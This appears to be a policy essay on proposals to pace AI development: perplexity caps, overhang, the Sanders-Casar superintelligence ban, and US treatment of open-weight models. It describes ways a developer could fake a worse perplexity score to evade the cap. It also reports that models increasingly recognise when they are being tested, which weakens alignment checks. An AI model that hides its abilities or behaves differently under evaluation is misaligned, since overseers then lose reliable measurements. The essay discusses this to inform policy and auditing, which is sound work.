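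In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes that companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the fear about authoritarian states seems to apply only to a pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

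### Pachocki's limit on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki's essay for OpenAI proposes a limit on the models themselves. Developers would agree on a first level, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none would pass until they had reached a concrete safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on the next level and the milestone for passing it.

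Pachocki warns that developers may not be testing today for the abilities the next models will have. He also expects current alignment checks to work less well as models more often recognise when they are being tested or trained. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, described a similar system of levels on the day of Amodei's announcement. According to UA.News, a company would have to show that it was protected against a level's risks before moving up to it, starting with whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman did not say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

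A limit on perplexity would catch efficient training runs that a compute threshold would miss, because it depends on how good the finished model is. Magic claims to have matched a leading open base model with about a fiftieth of the computation, and a run like that would fall under almost any cap on FLOP. But a perplexity limit restrains only developers who are close to it. Microsoft's latest base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, where lower is better, against 0.76 for one of OpenAI's own. If developers set the limit at 0.76, Microsoft and the developers of open models could keep pretraining stronger models until they reached it, catching up while the frontier stayed still.

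Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They worry first that a developer could cheat by building a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Whenever the test text contained a Z, the model would give the correct token a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single such token would make the model's perplexity infinite.

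Auditors would spot that trick at once, but a milder one could also work. If a company trained its model to give the correct token a thousandth of its proper probability in one case out of a hundred, the log-perplexity would rise by 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07. A true score of 0.70 would then appear as 0.77. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would still be hard to judge, such as a company that changed its tokenizer or trained its model to predict several tokens at once.

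They also consider the progress that the limit would still allow. They think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. That system could then most likely build still smarter AIs despite the limit on perplexity. They admit that nobody knows to what extent further post-training depends on better base models.

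The evidence on RL is mixed. Much AI research consists of writing and testing software, where a program can check the result, and Cursor gained a lot by applying RL to such work on a base model it had not built. But Shen and colleagues found in chess and mathematics experiments that RL is more effective on a better base model, and checking whether a research direction is good takes far longer than checking a piece of code. None of these experiments comes close to automating research, so the claim of Larsen and colleagues remains a judgement.

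They still support the limit. They argue that the gap in coverage makes it incomplete but not harmful, unless people treat it as enough and neglect other measures. A first common standard could also make it easier to add limits on post-training later. They would prefer a proposal that also restricted research on pretraining methods, and they want an independent third party to act as judge, which Pachocki's essay doesn't provide for.

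### Overhang

An overhang is progress that builds up unused during a pause. If researchers kept finding better pretraining methods while the limit on perplexity stopped companies from applying them fully, the methods would pile up. Somebody could leak or steal them, or a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once and quickly return to near the old trend. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI has this problem. If companies moved chips from capabilities research to other work, they could move them back. If they had to wait before using new models, they would have stronger models ready when the wait ended.

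AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions that must both hold for a limit on training compute to lead to rapid progress later. The limit must end suddenly or fail because developers evade it, and developers must be able to catch up to where they would have been without it. Otherwise, the overhang does little harm.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the second condition. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, and the largest training runs would also have grown threefold each year, a two-year pause would hold back an 81-fold (3² × 3²) increase in effective compute. In the worst case, the first run after the pause would use the whole increase at once, and the pause would have delayed progress without reducing it. In the best case, progress would resume at the old rate, and every later model would arrive two years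 late.

AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere between these cases. A company learns from each generation how to train the next, so skipping two would be difficult. New models also bring in revenue, investment and staff, so a company that released no better model for two years would have less of each. The analysis dates from the GPT-4 period, and its assumption that a company barred from larger runs probably would not switch its efforts to finding better algorithms now looks weaker. The overhang that worries Larsen and colleagues would form even without such a switch if research continued at the same speed, and it would form faster if AI systems did part of the research.

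The first condition depends on how a government or group of companies ends the limit. According to AI Impacts, the limit could end abruptly if it had a fixed expiry date, if the courts struck it down, or if politicians repealed it after a foreign rival made a sudden advance. AI Impacts recommends planning from the start for what comes afterwards, for example by raising the ceiling gradually.

Larsen and colleagues say that Pachocki's limit would create somewhat less overhang than a cap on general capabilities, because companies could keep improving their models after pretraining. The same holds for open models during a pause on large runs, when people could still apply better RL recipes to public weights. A limit that allows post-training therefore leaves less progress to arrive all at once when the pause ends, but it also prevents less progress during the pause. I think allowing post-training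 would be better only if the pause were certain to end abruptly.

Larsen and colleagues' general reply to the objection is that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time did good. Some limits might also last, or developers might lift them gradually, so the stored progress would not arrive all at once.

### The Sanders-Casar proposal

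Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter proposal in September. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules for reviewing models (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second is a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Under the second definition, a base model could count as superintelligent before anyone post-trained it, if easy post-training would give it those abilities.

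This addresses how far people can improve a released model more directly than a compute threshold does. But its effect depends almost entirely on how courts interpret "easily". A court could call s1's 26 minutes of fine-tuning easy and Cursor's training for Composer 2 difficult, and judges might disagree about the RL that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1. A court would also have to decide whether giving a model a better harness counts as modifying it.

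The summary also doesn't say which humans a system must match, and some people would argue that today's best models already match an average person on a broad range of tasks. The press release sets a higher bar by referring to systems that surpass human intelligence. Neither document defines "advanced AI development" or gives a figure in FLOP, so it is unclear whether the temporary pause would cover RL on an existing model or further training of an open one.

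The penalties would go further than those in the laws of Europe, California and New York. A company that tried to evade the bans could face what the summary calls the corporate death penalty, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. In principle, that includes someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home. The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It could do this with a model in a company's data centre, but it could not find every copy of a public model that met the definition.

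### Washington leaves open models out of its tests

In June, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials told American AI companies that Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not have to go through the programme's tests, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

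Because the programme is voluntary, the exemption removed no legal duty. But it meant that the government planned no check on these models before release, the only point when a check could prevent their spread. After release, a test can only warn people. Amodei had called for mandatory safety reviews of both open and closed models. Other technology leaders defended open models, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said they help strengthen the security of AI. Some officials had nevertheless considered restrictions.

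### Can open weights wait?

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, would leave open models alone for now. His *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years and will probably stay ahead. If the closed models are safe and an open one turns out to be dangerous, the closed ones will have had about six months to warn people and prepare a defence. Alexander doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, but he would rather wait for that to become clear than spend political effort on a ban.

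According to 4o4 AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert thinks critics wrongly equate downloading a model's weights with having the full system, when the holder also needs computing power and tools to get the same results. A related argument is that open models are still too weak to improve themselves by doing AI research, so for now someone who holds the weights can add only what human researchers and a limited number of chips allow.

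The argument about computing power holds for most people who download a model, since the best open weights don't fit on any consumer machine, but it doesn't hold for every company. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. Cursor's training for Composer 2 took an estimated 8 million GPU-hours, which 20,000 chips of the same speed would complete in about 17 days. A government that wanted to slow capability growth on open weights would have to worry much more about a few dozen organisations of this kind than about hobbyists.

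The argument about self-improvement is getting weaker. In November the research nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, the Associated Press reported. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about as well as the best public model did at the start of September. If models of roughly that strength contributed to Anthropic's gains, which the reported figures don't establish, open models can already speed up AI research for capable researchers.

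METR's estimate describes a company with very large clusters and many expert researchers, who can test a model's suggestions at once. It doesn't show that a model can improve itself unaided, or that a small team with public weights would benefit as much. For now, it supports Lambert's view that computing power is important. It also suggests that the closed labs could pull further ahead, which would make Alexander's six months of warning more valuable.

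That warning time exists only while the closed laboratories keep improving their models. During Anthropic's six-week delay, open developers could gain six weeks at most. If a pause stopped only the closed American laboratories, Chinese ones would match their best models in six or seven months, by ChinaTalk's estimate. After that, a dangerous capability could appear first in an open model, with no warning time.
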